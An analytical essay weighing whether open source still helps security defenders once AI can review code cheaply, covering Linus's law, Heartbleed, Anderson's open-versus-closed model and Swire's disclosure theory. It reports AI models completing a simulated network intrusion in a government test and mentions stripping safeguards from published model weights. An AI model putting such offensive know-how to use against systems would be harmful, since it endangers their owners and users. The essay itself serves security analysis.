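# Does transparency still favour defenders when AI can read code at almost no cost?

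## What did "many eyes make bugs shallow" claim?

Anyone may read the source code of open-source software, the text that programmers write, and usually copy and change it. The Linux operating system is open source, and so is much of the code that encrypts web traffic. Makers of closed-source software, such as Microsoft Windows, keep their source code private and ship only a version that machines can run. Since the late 1990s, advocates of open source have argued that public code is safer because more people can find and report its flaws, while critics have answered that attackers can read it too. For most of that time, the dispute was about how many people read the code and how well. By 2026, AI systems do much of the reading for both attackers and defenders at little cost, and it is no longer obvious who benefits when code is public.

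### One flaw, from birth to repair

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain a small program that shrinks photographs, and thousands of websites use it. In March 2021 one of them writes a new routine. The text she types is the source code. Another program, called a compiler, turns it into a binary, the machine-readable form in which software ships. People can hardly read a binary without special tools. Her routine reads the picture's size from the first few bytes of the file, sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in. She forgets to check that the picture is no larger than the recorded size. Nobody notices the mistake, because cameras record the size correctly.

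The omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. An attacker who uploads a doctored picture that is larger than its labelled size can overwrite the neighbouring memory with their own instructions and take over the web server. A working attack like this is called an exploit. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare.

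In June 2024 a researcher reads the routine and spots the missing check. She follows the custom of coordinated disclosure and reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, rather than publishing it at once or selling it. They agree on an embargo, during which everyone keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a patch, the small code change that adds the check. They also obtain a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, part of a naming scheme that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, so that everyone who discusses the flaw means the same one. In August they release the patched version with a public warning.

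Publishing the fix temporarily increases the danger, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and every website that hasn't installed the update is still open to attack. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that its fix is public but not everyone has installed it. A hospital that updates its server in November has been exposed for three months to attackers who know exactly where the flaw is. The vulnerability lifetime, which runs from the flaw's entry into the code until its fix, was three years and five months. Remediation covers everything after discovery, from confirming the flaw to writing, releasing and installing the fix.

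If a company had written the same routine as closed source, the researcher would have had only the binary to study, and the company could have fixed any flaw its own staff found without telling anyone. The update would still have given attackers clues about the flaw. Josh Aas of ISRG (2026), a non-profit that works on internet security, warns makers of closed software that attackers can compare the old and new binaries and use AI to build exploits against customers who are slow to update.

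### What Raymond claimed

The slogan comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), in which the programmer Eric Raymond contrasted two ways of building software. In the cathedral, a small group works in isolation and releases rarely. In the bazaar, hundreds of volunteers work on the code in public and new versions appear constantly; Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, sometimes released more than one a day in the early 1990s. Raymond attributed the bazaar's success to what he named Linus's law, which holds that with enough testers and fellow developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious. The better-known short version, from the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

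Raymond supported the claim with an argument as well as an example. The software engineer Fred Brooks had observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because N people who all need to talk to one another have N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, or 4,950 for 100 people. Raymond replied that bug hunters don't need to talk to one another, only to a small core group, so 100 of them with a single coordinator need just 100 lines. They also differ in their tools, habits and machines, so each tries a different, partly random sample of the things a program can do. Raymond thought many such samples were better for finding a difficult bug than a few taken by better programmers. Access to the source also makes reports more useful, because users can point to the faulty line instead of only describing a symptom, as they would with just the binary, and the developer often needs only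 a quick look.

Some arithmetic, which is not Raymond's own, helps in judging the idea. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of spotting a given flaw, the probability that at least one of them spots it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Raymond tested his theory on a mail program called fetchmail, which had 287 people on its mailing list in November 2000. If each of them had a one per cent chance of spotting the flaw, the probability that somebody would spot it is about 94 per cent. But *n* should include only the people who search. If only five of the 287 do, the probability drops to about 5 per cent, however many others are allowed to read the code. It drops further if those five tend to miss the same flaws.

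So the law combines several claims, and each can fail while the others hold. It assumes that people may look at the code, that qualified people do, that those who find a bug tell the maintainers instead of exploiting or selling it, that somebody has the time and skill to write a fix, and that users install it. An open-source licence guarantees only the first. Torvalds himself separated finding a bug from fixing it, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction but held that both tend to happen quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, was less hopeful. Stenberg (2015), in *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, offered his own version, "eventually, bugs are found", and pointed out that the law doesn't guarantee that bugs are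 found quickly or by someone friendly.

Raymond was also writing about bugs in general, and security flaws are harder for users to notice than most bugs. More users find more crashes because people whose programs crash complain or look for the cause, but a missing security check doesn't disrupt their work. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, explains that attackers typically send data in a form that never occurs in normal use, so neither ordinary use nor tests with correct input will expose the flaw. Finding it takes someone with the right training who is looking for it. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* distinguishes the people who use a program from those who read its code, and quotes the programmer Jeremy Zawodny's remark that few open-source hackers are security experts. Raymond's best evidence, that Linux ran for months or years without a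 crash, is good evidence about crashes but rather weak evidence about security.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

People often confuse Linus's law with an older rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers in a French military journal. One was that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows the method, so its secrecy should depend only on a key that the users can change. He was advising designers to assume that the enemy already knows their design. He did not conclude that armies should publish their ciphers, or claim that publication would reveal flaws. An army could follow his rule and still keep its cipher machine in a safe. A project that published all its code would break the rule if it left a master password in that code.

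Kerckhoffs's principle gives openness some indirect support, because a system that meets it loses little when its design is published. Most real software does not meet it. A program with an undiscovered vulnerability is safe only as long as nobody notices the flaw, which is the kind of dependence on secrecy that Kerckhoffs wanted to rule out.

The case for secrecy is that published source saves an attacker the work of reconstructing a program from its binary. He needs only one flaw, while the defenders have to worry about all of them, and he can watch the developers make repairs. AI has strengthened this old worry. In *Is open source more secure at the current level of AI?*, a thread on a Linux user group's mailing list in April 2026, one member suggested that AI's ability to find exploitable bugs is, or soon will be, the main security weakness of open source. A project might release code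 that no AI has checked, or that only a weaker AI than the attacker's has checked. Aas tells all projects to audit their code with AI before attackers do, "particularly if your software is open source".

Both camps rely on the fact that anyone can read the code. That fact alone doesn't settle their disagreement, and the security engineer Ross Anderson showed that under idealised assumptions, its benefits to attackers and defenders cancel out. The outcome depends on who reads the code and what they do afterwards.

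### Heartbleed

The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in April 2014, showed that hardly anyone had been reading the code of OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large share of web servers use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other computer sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message, so an attacker could send almost nothing, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

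The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users the following March. Robin Seggelmann, the volunteer who wrote it, said that both he and his reviewer had missed the error, as Datamation reported. As far as anyone knows, the error went unnoticed until 21 March 2014, when Neel Mehta of Google found it while reviewing the source code. Twelve days later, engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently, which the field calls rediscovery. Their finding received its own CVE number, a duplicate that should not be used, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, the firm's public page on the flaw. OpenSSL released a fix of a few lines on 7 April.

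Heartbleed was a simple mistake of a well-known type, yet it remained for two years and three months in code that anyone could read. Bruce Schneier, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. The project had one full-time developer, and its other contributors were mostly volunteers with day jobs. Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation, told LinuxInsider that donations in the previous year were less than $2,000. According to OpenSSL (2023), the Linux Foundation raised enough money after the scandal to pay two people full-time for three years and to commission a security audit.

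Many automated tools routinely examined OpenSSL, but Wheeler shows that most of the leading ones could not have caught this flaw because the code was too convoluted for them, so a lack of scrutiny does not fully explain why it was missed. The Finnish engineers found it with a tool that feeds unusual input to a running program, a method that does not depend on published source. Attackers seem to have missed the flaw too. In traffic records from four networks, Durumeric and colleagues found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before the announcement. Attempts began less than 24 hours after it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Nearly two months later, 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Targeted attacks elsewhere may have come earlier, but this evidence suggests that two years of openness had done very little for either side, and that the harm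 came in the n-day period, when everyone knew where to look.

Defenders of Linus's law replied that it holds only if many eyes are really looking and understand what they see (Meshed Insights, 2014). Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, making a similar point about this and other damaging flaws in open-source code: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." The reply is fair, but if every surviving bug proves only that there were too few eyeballs, no bug can ever count against the law. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular program would then have to find out how many people read its code, because the law alone would give no reason to trust it.

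Some people in open-source security have since given up on the law. Josh Bressers, writing in April 2026 on his site Open Source Security, calls it something that "wasn't ever really a thing". People who point AI models at open-source projects keep telling him that they find vulnerabilities everywhere, in large projects and small ones, and he infers that nobody had been looking. If much of the code was still good, he suspects it was because its developers feared that someone *might* look and judge them. His inference works against the strong reading of the law, which holds that public code ends up nearly free of flaws. It doesn't establish whether closed code was any better, because outsiders couldn't run the same check on its source.

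### When skilled reading becomes cheap

Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, explain why so much flawed software went unexploited for so long. Good engineering protected some of it, and "a scarcity of elite attention" protected the rest. The few people able to exploit difficult flaws would learn even the memory layout of font libraries, because it helped them break into web browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets. They seldom bothered with routers, printers and hospital databases, though these were easier to attack. The leading AI agents now search whole code bases for vulnerabilities, which ends the shortage. In the formula above, *n* used to depend on how many experts took an interest, but it now depends largely on a budget. Copies of one model may well share blind spots, however, and so count for less than the same number of people.

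Both defenders and attackers can buy this attention, so Linus's law could come true without necessarily favouring defenders. Money can supply the qualified readers that OpenSSL lacked, but it does not ensure that maintainers receive the findings, because an AI agent reports to whoever runs it. Maintainers also still have to repair the flaws. For each vulnerability, Bressers notes, they have to write an advisory, get a CVE number, perhaps warn other projects, and publish all of it at the moment of release. He reckons that even before AI, disclosure was "a thousand times more work" than discovery. The figure is rhetorical, but if he is even roughly right, Torvalds's remark that finding is the bigger challenge no longer holds for security flaws, and openness will help defenders only where someone can keep up with the reports.

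People now apply the same reasoning, that publishing code lets outsiders search it for flaws and propose repairs, to model weights and interpretability findings. Publishing a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine its behaviour, lets anyone download, run and study the model, but also alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Publishing its findings may help developers correct a model, but may equally help someone else manipulate it.

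## In theory, whom does openness help?

Ross Anderson, of Cambridge University, proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that in an ideal world a program is equally secure whether its source is open or closed. He expanded the proof in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). He did not think this held for real programs. He compared his result to an economic theorem that every well-behaved form of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that make them differ.

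### Why the benefits cancel

The proof uses a result from the study of software reliability. Suppose a program has many bugs, random testing triggers each one at its own average rate of E times an hour, and developers remove each bug the first time it appears. A day of testing will almost always remove a bug that appears every ten minutes on average, but will rarely remove one that appears once a century. The probability that a bug remains after T hours is exp(−ET), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The bug's expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is its rate multiplied by this probability, or E × exp(−ET).

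That product is small for easy bugs, because testers have probably removed them, and small for very hard ones, because they hardly ever show up. It is largest, at roughly 0.37/T, for bugs that take about T hours to find, so N bugs together can't produce a failure rate above 0.37N/T. Anderson credits Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield with the first proof, in 1996, that the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/T in the worst case. Anderson and two colleagues then showed that, on average, a large system's failure rate after T hours of testing and repair is about K/T, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The formula holds over a wide range, in which the tests far outnumber the original bugs but cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

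Reliability of this kind takes a lot of testing, because doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. If K is 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures. Vulnerabilities are bugs too, so Anderson applies the formula to attackers, who are in effect testing the program for bugs to exploit.

Now suppose that nobody has the source. Let λ, the source advantage, be the number of times faster a reviewer finds a flaw with the source than without it. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the source achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with it, so more flaws remain. An attacker who had the source would then find one in about 2,000 hours. Without it, the attacker works five times more slowly and needs 10,000 hours, exactly as long as if the program had been open all along. In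 symbols, testing without the source raises the failure rate from K/T to λK/T, and attacking without it brings the rate back to K/T.

### What the proof assumes

Anderson explicitly assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, and that they are independent of one another and alike in their statistical distribution. He also assumes that testers find bugs at random and developers fix each one immediately. He then spends half of the 2005 paper on how real software departs from these assumptions.

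Prompt repair is the least realistic assumption. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers postpone updates that might break something, and in 2005 most attacks over networks used flaws for which a patch already existed. Anderson once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent the whole period arguing about whose fault the flaw was. Openness can make this problem worse, because testers with the source find more bugs and the vendor's staff then have to fix many more of them to reach the same level of security. Anderson thought that avoiding this extra work might sometimes be a good reason to stay closed.

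Real bugs also resemble one another, which can help either side. Many vulnerabilities of the time were stack overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory. Attackers could write one tool to look for them everywhere, but defenders could then build protection against the whole class into compilers. Defenders did worse with the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which few people outside the payment industry had looked at for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

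Testers also don't search at random. Experienced ones concentrate on new code, where most bugs are, and Anderson thought source access gave attackers a real advantage by showing them which code is new. K and T may also differ between open and closed projects. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so it should have had 10 to 20 times as much testing and correspondingly fewer flaws, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson guessed that Linux compensated with better code or more effective testing.

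Evidence for the K/T formula is mixed. Anderson pointed to data in which the supply of vulnerabilities declined very slowly, as the formula predicts. But *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) reports that when Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya fitted several models to the records of real systems, Anderson's fit worst. Anderson and Moore conceded in a later survey, *Information Security Economics*, that the choice between open and closed may be an empirical question, which depends on how closely a given system follows the standard model.

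### When the vendor has the source and nobody else does

The cancellation also requires that the people testing a closed program lack its source, but the vendor has it. Anderson thought this hardly mattered, because a few dozen paid testers work on the source for some months and then tens of thousands of outsiders try the finished product. The outsiders' testing soon swamps the vendor's, even if λ is as high as 100. A simple extension of his formula, which is illustrative and not his own, shows what happens when the vendor does a larger share of the testing.

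Let attackers spend effort *a*, the vendor *v* and outside defenders *o*, all measured in hours. If the code is open, everyone works with the source. The defenders have put in *v* + *o* hours of effective testing, and the attackers discover flaws at the rate

K*a* / (*v* + *o*).

If the code is closed, an outsider's hour is worth only 1/λ of an hour with the source. The defenders' effective testing is *v* + *o*/λ and the attackers' effective effort is *a*/λ. Dividing one by the other and multiplying top and bottom by λ gives

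K*a* / (λ*v* + *o*).

The ratio of the open rate to the closed rate is therefore (λ*v* + *o*)/(*v* + *o*), or 1 + (λ − 1) × *v*/(*v* + *o*), where *v*/(*v* + *o*) is the vendor's share of all defensive effort. If that share is zero, the ratio is 1, which is Anderson's tie. If the vendor does all the defensive work, publishing the code multiplies the attackers' discoveries by λ. Anderson's own case is close to a tie, since with 50 paid testers, 50,000 outsiders who work equally long, and a λ of 100, the ratio is only 1.1. But the ratio never falls below 1, so openness can at best match closure in this model as long as publication changes nobody's effort.

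| λ | Vendor's effort *v* | Outsiders' effort *o* | Attackers' discoveries, open ÷ closed | Outside effort at which open code draws level | The same, if openness also doubles the attackers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 1.4 | 130 | 270 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 4.6 | 370 | 830 |
| 1.2 | 90 | 10 | 1.18 | 28 | 146 |

AI pushes the ratio in two opposite directions. A vendor that once depended on outsiders can now buy as much review as it can afford and run it on secret source code. That is the change from the first row to the second, where publishing the code would more than quadruple the attackers' discoveries. But if AI also learns to read binaries almost as well as source, λ falls towards 1. In the third row the vendor still does 90 per cent of the work, but secrecy gives it little protection, and at λ = 1 would give it none. How far λ has fallen has to be measured. The ratio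 also does not measure how safe the program is in absolute terms, since a vendor that buys more review makes its program safer whether or not it publishes the code.

Publication may attract new defenders, as Linus's law predicts. If outside effort rises from *o* to *o*′, openness favours defenders when *o*′ exceeds (λ − 1)*v* + *o*. In the first row, outsiders would have to work 130 hours instead of 90, which seems achievable. They would have to do 37 times as much work as before in the second row, and a little less than three times as much in the third.

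The same publicity can attract attackers. If their effort rises from *a* to *a*′, opening the code helps defenders only when *o*′ exceeds (*a*′/*a*)(λ*v* + *o*) − *v*. The last column shows how much more outside effort this requires. In the third row, doubling the attackers' effort raises the necessary outside effort from 28 to 146. So even where secrecy hides almost nothing, a project that draws many more attackers than defenders can become less secure by opening its code.

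Härtig and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. They object that both sides in Anderson's model passively observe a program that fails at random, which conceals the advantage of a vendor that always has the source. In their own model, attackers and defenders race to find each flaw. Their example is a program with a million lines of code, 15 security flaws and 500 attackers. If having the source makes flaws ten times easier to find, a closed project would need 1,455 defenders for a 60 per cent chance of finding all 15 first, and an open project would need 15,630. They conclude that obscurity is an effective deterrent. The open project needs about 11 times as many defenders, which is close to the tenfold advantage of having the source. The formula above gives roughly the same ratio when outsiders contribute nothing to the defence of closed code. Härtig and colleagues leave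 out this outside help, so their figures apply to the case most favourable to secrecy.

They also find that defenders can never be sure of winning, however many there are. This is because the attackers win their race if both sides find a flaw on the same day. If ties went to the defenders, this limit on their chances would disappear. They justify the rule by pointing out that an attacker can release a half-tested exploit, while defenders have to test a patch, distribute it and rely on users to install it. So the limit reflects how long it takes to get fixes installed, and has little to do with how many people read the code.

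### What might improve once the code is public

In *Increased security through open source*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman and Bart Jacobs (2008) believe that publishing source code changes people's behaviour enough to outweigh the help it gives attackers. They define a system's security only by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, and risk also takes into account the damage an attack would do. Publishing the source adds no vulnerabilities, so security stays the same at first, but exposure rises because attackers can see the flaws more easily.

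They expect both to improve over time. Users can look for flaws themselves or hire a reviewer of their choice. They can also repair what they find, whereas only the vendor can repair closed code, and the vendor may take months or may have gone out of business. The authors add that developers who know that strangers will read their work have to write it more carefully or lose respect. More careful programming lowers K in the formula. To make up for the attackers' gains in the table with no extra help from outsiders, K would have to be 29 per cent lower in the first row, 78 per cent lower in the second and 15 per cent lower in the third. More careful programming might plausibly achieve the 15 per cent reduction, but hardly the 78 per cent one.

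Hoepman and Jacobs also doubt that vendors can keep their source secret for long. The code of Diebold's voting machines got onto the internet and turned out to contain serious errors. When part of the source of Windows NT leaked, somebody published an exploit based on it within days. A vendor that relies on a high λ can suddenly lose its whole advantage, and attackers can then read code that no outsider has checked.

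Much of their case depends on outsiders actually reviewing the code. They mention the objection that nobody qualified may do so, and that many open projects are abandoned after a burst of activity, but they don't answer it directly. Heartbleed later showed that the objection was serious. They also limit their argument to general-purpose computers. It may not apply to embedded software, such as the code inside a household appliance, because owners often can't update it, and a flaw that outsiders discover may stay unpatched for years.

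### When hiding works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, asked more generally when disclosure helps security. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains how both can be right. It sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

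| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that published the position of its minefields would help the enemy a great deal and its own side very little. News of an unpatched vulnerability is valuable to both sides, so it belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. This is why researchers who follow coordinated disclosure tell the maintainers first. Advocates of open source place published code in the top right-hand corner. According to Swire, they assume that disclosure tells attackers little they couldn't learn anyway, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to other users. Secrecy becomes more useful whenever one of these assumptions fails.

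Whether attackers could have learned the secret anyway depends largely on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it because they saw him fall or heard about it from him. Hiding works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can return, learn from each attempt and share what they learned. In the 2004 version, according to *Swire on Disclosure* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the variable L stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack.

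Secrecy is a weak defence for mass-market software. Dave Aitel (2004), in an exchange with Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, pointed out that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can attack it as often as he likes. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program that runs on someone else's computer, where the attacker may not have continuous access. His exception covers much of today's software, which companies run on their own servers and customers reach through a web browser. Outsiders don't even have the binary, so λ should be much higher than for a program on their own machines, and the company may notice repeated probing and block it. Cheap AI mainly helps attackers who can experiment in private, and it is less useful where every attempt might raise an alarm.

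Some secrets also stay hidden after repeated attacks. In Swire's example, a burglar who falls into a pit shows his friends where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it. A company can therefore publish its code and still keep secret how it detects intruders.

Swire emphasises how defenders are organised. An army knows who its members are and can order them to adopt a new defence, so it doesn't need to disclose it publicly. Disclosure is more valuable when thousands of strangers use a product and nobody can notify only the honest ones or order users to act. Automatic updates complicate this distinction, because a vendor that can install a patch on every customer's machine is closer to the army than to a volunteer project whose users must learn of the flaw and act themselves.

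Firms also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with safety. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's 2006 article considers competitive motives as well as security ones. A firm may hide its code as a trade secret, or publish it because an open standard attracts business. In the 2001 draft, Swire argued that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. Anderson mentions that Microsoft managers once defended closed source by arguing that publishing the code would provoke patent lawsuits. A vendor's preference for closed code is therefore weak evidence that closure makes its customers safer.

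### A lone attacker and a well-funded tester

A ratio between open and closed code doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that even a modest attacker can break any large program. He supposed that Windows 2000 contained a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the full Windows source code and dozens of PhDs, and can draw on 10 million hours of testing a year.

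Paddy can use any bug. There are a million of them, so he finds about one every 1,000 hours, or one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the same year, but that the probability that Paddy's is among them is only 10 per cent.

The figures given for Brian are ten times too high. At 1,000 hours a bug, 10 million hours a year yield 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also 1 per cent. The error doesn't weaken Anderson's argument, since the correct figures make Brian's position even worse.

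Anderson also says that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, which treats a random search as if it worked through the bugs in order. If M is the mean time to find one particular bug, the probability of finding it within T hours is 1 − exp(−T/M). Here M is 1 billion hours, so ten years at 10 million hours a year gives a T/M of 0.1 and a probability of 9.5 per cent. Ten times as many hours would raise it to 63 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, Brian would need 3 billion hours, or 300 years.

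If Brian could do that much testing, only about 50,000 of the million bugs would be left, and Paddy would need some 20,000 hours, or twenty years of evenings, to find one. Cheap AI review might make that much testing possible, but Paddy can use AI too. Suppose it makes both of them a thousand times faster. Paddy does one ten-thousandth of the searching, so over the whole contest he finds about 100 of the million bugs before Brian does, with or without AI. But AI cuts the time he needs to find nearly all of those 100 from some three centuries to less than four months, after which very few bugs are left to find. This assumes that Microsoft repairs every bug immediately and adds no new ones, though Anderson joked that Brian's reports would become "such a firehose" that Microsoft would stop reading them.

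The calculation also assumes that all the bugs are equally hard to find. In Anderson's theorem their difficulty varies widely, and the failure rate falls only as K/T, with no sudden drop. How much a defender gains from cheap AI therefore depends heavily on whether extensive testing can find all of a program's flaws.

Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1 per cent of the bugs threaten security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers instead of working alone, but that still takes far fewer resources than an adequate defence. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of flaws. Or developers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it, although he expected commercial pressure to prevent this. None of these depends on whether the source is open, and Paddy still gets in even though Brian has the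 source.

### Security as a spending contest

In April 2026 the writer Drew Breunig drew a similar lesson from a test of AI models. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) concluded that defenders have to spend more tokens on finding exploits in their own system than attackers will spend. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. The title refers to cryptocurrencies, in which participants compete by spending on computing. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had built the test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimated would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens and cost about $12,500. The institute saw no sign of diminishing returns up to that budget. By July, according to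 Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, five publicly released models had completed the same attack. The best succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3, the only one with open weights, in one of ten.

The institute tested only how well models break into a network, but Breunig's rule covers finding flaws in software generally. Even outspending the attacker may not be enough. Brian outspent Paddy by 10,000 to one, but Paddy still found a bug a year that Brian had missed, because Brian's testing covered so little of the program. In the race that Härtig and colleagues describe, defenders who only match the attackers would find any one flaw first about half the time, but would find all 15 flaws first about once in 33,000 tries.

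Defenders can start earlier than attackers, an advantage the rule leaves out. Breunig expects developers to add a "hardening" stage before release, in which AI searches for exploits until the budget runs out. A closed vendor can do this before any outsider sees the code. A project that writes its code in public, as in Raymond's bazaar, shows attackers every new line the day a contributor adds it, unless its members first check each change in private.

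Breunig nevertheless thinks the contest favours open source, for a financial reason. Some programmers had begun to use AI to write their own replacements for small open-source libraries, so that they would no longer have to trust code from strangers. He answers that if the companies that rely on a library pay to secure it, it will probably end up safer than anything one of them could afford alone. He extends Linus's law to count the tokens spent on examining code as well as the people who read it. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the post the same day, added that all of a library's users benefit from the tokens that anyone spends on securing it. If a thousand companies each have $1,000 for security review, together they can buy a million-dollar audit of one shared library, but if each writes a private replacement, each can afford only a $1,000 audit of its own code.

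Breunig concedes that attackers will spend more on a popular library than on a private replacement, because an exploit for it is worth more. If attackers' and defenders' spending both rose a thousandfold, the shared library would be no safer than the private ones. It is safer only if attackers' spending grows more slowly than the number of users who pay to secure it.

The comparison is also between shared and private code, and closed software can be shared too. Microsoft, for example, spreads the cost of reviewing Windows over all its customers through the price. With open source, a customer can also commission a review of the source without the vendor's permission, and spend more on it than the vendor would.

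It is less certain whether customers will pay. Anderson and Moore describe the economist Hal Varian's analysis of defences that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as software testing may. In his analysis, those who gain most relative to their costs do the work and the others free-ride, as OpenSSL's users did before Heartbleed. AI makes a contribution cheaper, but each company still has the same reason to wait for another to pay. The best hope for a shared library may be one large user with so much to lose that it pays for the whole audit and sends the findings to the maintainers.

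## Before AI, did vulnerabilities last longer in open or in closed code?

If strangers read public code and report the flaws they find, flaws should not last as long in open code as in closed code. Researchers have been trying to check this for two decades. Their direct comparisons of open and closed code all use data from 2016 or earlier, and the newest figures for open code alone end in January 2025. This evidence therefore predates cheap AI review and comes from a time when people and conventional tools did almost all the searching.

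Nobody has shown that flaws last longer in one kind of code than in the other. Ablon and Bogart came closest to testing this directly in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that flaws known only to one secretive group stayed hidden from the public for an average of 6.5 years in open code and 6.9 years in closed code, but their sample was so small that the true difference could be large in either direction.

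### Four intervals with one name

Researchers use "lifetime" for at least four different intervals. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014, has unusually well-documented dates for all of them.

| Interval | What it mainly depends on | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to discovery | How many skilled people are looking | 811 days |
| Discovery to fix | How quickly the maintainers work | 17 days |
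| Disclosure to fix | Whether the finder kept quiet until a fix was ready | None, as both came on the same day |
| Fix to installation | How quickly users update | After nearly two months, 3 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable |

OpenSSL would seem badly neglected to a researcher who measured only the first interval, but perfect if they measured only the third. Linus's law is mainly about the first two intervals. Public code might shorten the first by attracting readers and the second by attracting people who can write a fix, but it does little to get a hospital to install an update.

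The third interval is also hard to measure, because coordinated disclosure aims to reduce it to zero. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, wanted to time it for thousands of open-source packages. Many reports had no exact disclosure date, and some listed a date after the patched version had come out, so the researchers measured a different interval.

Whether open or closed code looks safer can depend on whether one counts all known flaws or only the unpatched ones, as two web browsers show. Microsoft released the closed-source Internet Explorer 7 on 18 October 2006, and Mozilla released the open-source Firefox 2 six days later. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, counted the flaws that a public American database listed for each browser by the end of January 2009. Internet Explorer had 74 and Firefox had 167. Four weeks later, Microsoft still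 had no patch for 49 of its 74 flaws, while Mozilla had none for 34 of its 167.

These figures are counts rather than durations, but they relate to different intervals. The number of published flaws reflects how quickly people discover them and choose to announce them, and the number still unpatched reflects what the vendor does afterwards. Severity also complicates the ranking, because Microsoft was evidently fixing the worst flaws in Internet Explorer first. On a ten-point scale, the median severity was 9.3 for the flaws it had patched and 5.0 for those it had not.

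### How vendors treated known flaws

The browsers were two of the 17 widely used packages that Schryen compared, nine closed and eight open. He chose programs that do similar jobs, took their published flaws from the database, and looked up the patches by hand on vendors' sites and elsewhere. In the median open package, 17.6 per cent of the published flaws had no patch, against 30.4 per cent in the median closed one. The figures for individual products make open source's advantage less clear.

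| Type of program | Closed source: share of known flaws unpatched | Open source: share of known flaws unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Internet Explorer 7: 66% | Firefox 2: 20% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 65% | Thunderbird 1: 5% |
| Web server | IIS 5: 48% | Apache 2: 26% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003: 4% | OpenOffice 2: 21% |
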